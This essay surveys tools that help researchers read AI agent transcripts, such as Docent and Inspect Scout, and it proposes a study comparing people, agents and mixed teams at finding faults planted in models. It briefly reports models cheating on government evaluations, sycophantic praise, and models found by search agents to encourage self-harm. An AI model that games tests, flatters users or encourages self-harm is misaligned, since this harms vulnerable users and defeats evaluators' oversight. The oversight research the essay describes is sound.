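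Researchers now also study prompts and possible answers. *Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) combines many possible continuations of a prompt to reveal biases that would not be visible in a single answer.

Several of these tools no longer rely on visual inspection alone. AgentTrails uses a language model to summarise the patterns in its graphs. *ReasoningLens* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) arranges a model's long written reasoning in a hierarchy that people can open level by level, while an automated auditor checks for errors.

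### Docent and agents that investigate

*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system built around the kind of automatic reading that LLM Comparator's designers had abandoned. The user describes a behaviour in plain words, and Docent turns the description into a rubric, a detailed set of rules that a language model applies to every transcript. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the model first checks each transcript for attempts to open files that don't exist and notes the reason, and a later step groups these cases by cause. People can label individual runs themselves and refine the rules. Transluce has also added an agent that takes broader questions, such as why a model fails on a particular benchmark.

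Writing the rules involves choices that the transcripts can't settle. People disagree about what counts as sycophancy, as a speaker points out in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. Suppose a model praises a mediocre poem because its author is nervous. Whether this is sycophancy or tact depends on what the user cares about, and Docent would report different rates of sycophancy for the same transcripts depending on what the user decides. The need to make these choices is a stronger argument for human involvement than the errors of current programs, because better programs won't remove that need.

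According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a careers page that features Transluce, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test for agents. Researchers used Docent to trace the drop to time-outs, which affected 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. That explanation is plausible. If the older model solved 45% of the tasks and every time-out counted as a failure, it would have succeeded in 63% of the runs it finished (45 of 71), and the newer one in 75% (38.5 of 51). But the finished runs were probably on easier tasks, so the researchers would have to repeat the test with a longer time limit to be sure.

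Government evaluators have also adopted the approach. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports using AI tools to find and fix cases of models cheating on its tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own tool, and in *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* it recommends analyzing transcripts to find out why an agent fails as well as how often.

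Some programs also choose where to look. Transluce trained agents to search for prompts that make a model misbehave, and the agents found models that encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. 3Blue1Brown lists this among behaviours that were previously unknown, so programs can find something unexpected too. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system that chooses experiments from a library of 32 methods and runs them on a model's internals. The library's notes include a warning, similar to Leavitt and Morcos's, that a large value doesn't prove that a component is necessary.

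Agents have yet to show that they benefit much from looking inside a model. In *Would this change your answer?*, activation-reading tools did not improve agents' predictions of how a model would behave. This result also raises doubts about exploration by people, because those who explore activations hope to learn the same thing.

### Comparing people, agents and both together

A fair comparison would start with models that contain planted faults. One group of people would search them with a visual system, AI agents would search them alone, and a second group of people would direct the agents. All three would have the same budget, including the cost of people's time. The comparison would need to record which faults each group found, as well as how many. Suppose the agents find 28 of 40 faults and the people using the visual system find 16. If 14 of those 16 are also among the agents' 28, the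 people have added only two, but if six are, they have added ten and it would be a mistake to leave them out.

Researchers who expect automation to replace browsing would be right if people added almost nothing and did no better with agents than the agents did alone. The case for human exploration would be much stronger if people and agents together found more real faults than agents alone, without reporting more false ones. A test should include some kinds of faults that neither the participants nor the agents have been told about, because the main argument for browsing is that people notice surprises, and a search for familiar faults favours whoever can read the most text.

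The comparison also needs a group of people who direct agents but receive text-only reports, because people may be needed to choose questions and judge answers even if they don't need to explore anything by eye. LLM Comparator's users were happiest with its table of text, and much of what Docent produces could be a list. If the group with text-only reports did as well as the group with coordinated views, model builders would still have to supervise the search but would have little reason to use a visual analytics system for it.
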